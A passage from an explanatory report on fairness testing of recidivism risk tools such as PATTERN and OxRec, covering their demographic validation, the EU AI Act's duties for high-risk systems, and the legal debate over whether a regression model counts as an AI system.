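The department must validate the system every year and publish the results. It must also check whether prisoners with the same risk classification reoffend at different rates in different demographic groups. This check is close to the test that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, and it does not require equal false positive rates.

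The department's reviews report results by race and sex. The December 2021 review found that PATTERN overestimated general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners, and underestimated violent reoffending for some minority groups. Publishing these results gave critics evidence that nobody had for OxRec, though it did not remove the disparities.

### What European law requires

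Under the EU's AI Act, systems that help law enforcement authorities predict reoffending count as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. They must also make the system appropriately accurate and state its accuracy in the instructions, including its performance for particular groups where appropriate. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias. The Act does not set a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups.

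Most of these duties will apply to OxRec from 2 August 2030, because it is an existing system used by a public authority. A new tool would have to comply sooner, and OxRec might have to as well if retraining significantly changed its design. The duty to train staff in using AI already applies.

The probation service argues that OxRec is not an AI system because it does not keep learning. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, reject that argument because the AI Act's definition does not require a system to learn after launch. But they think it is unclear whether a conventional regression has the capacity for "inference" that the definition requires. A broad reading of "inference" could cover ordinary statistics in many fields, while a narrow one could exclude tools that affect a person's freedom. The EU's Court of Justice will ultimately have to decide.

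The officers' role also matters because the Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling. The Inspectorate considers that OxRec complies with this ban because officers make their own assessment. That argument would fail if they merely copied the score.

Canadian rules may also change. In October 2026, the Law Commission of Ontario published its final recommendations on the subject in *AI in Criminal Justice*.

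The Dutch probation service already had duties that do not depend on how AI is defined. Privacy law required it to assess the risks of profiling, but it had not done so for OxRec when the Inspectorate investigated. The constitutional ban on discrimination has applied since the tool was first used.
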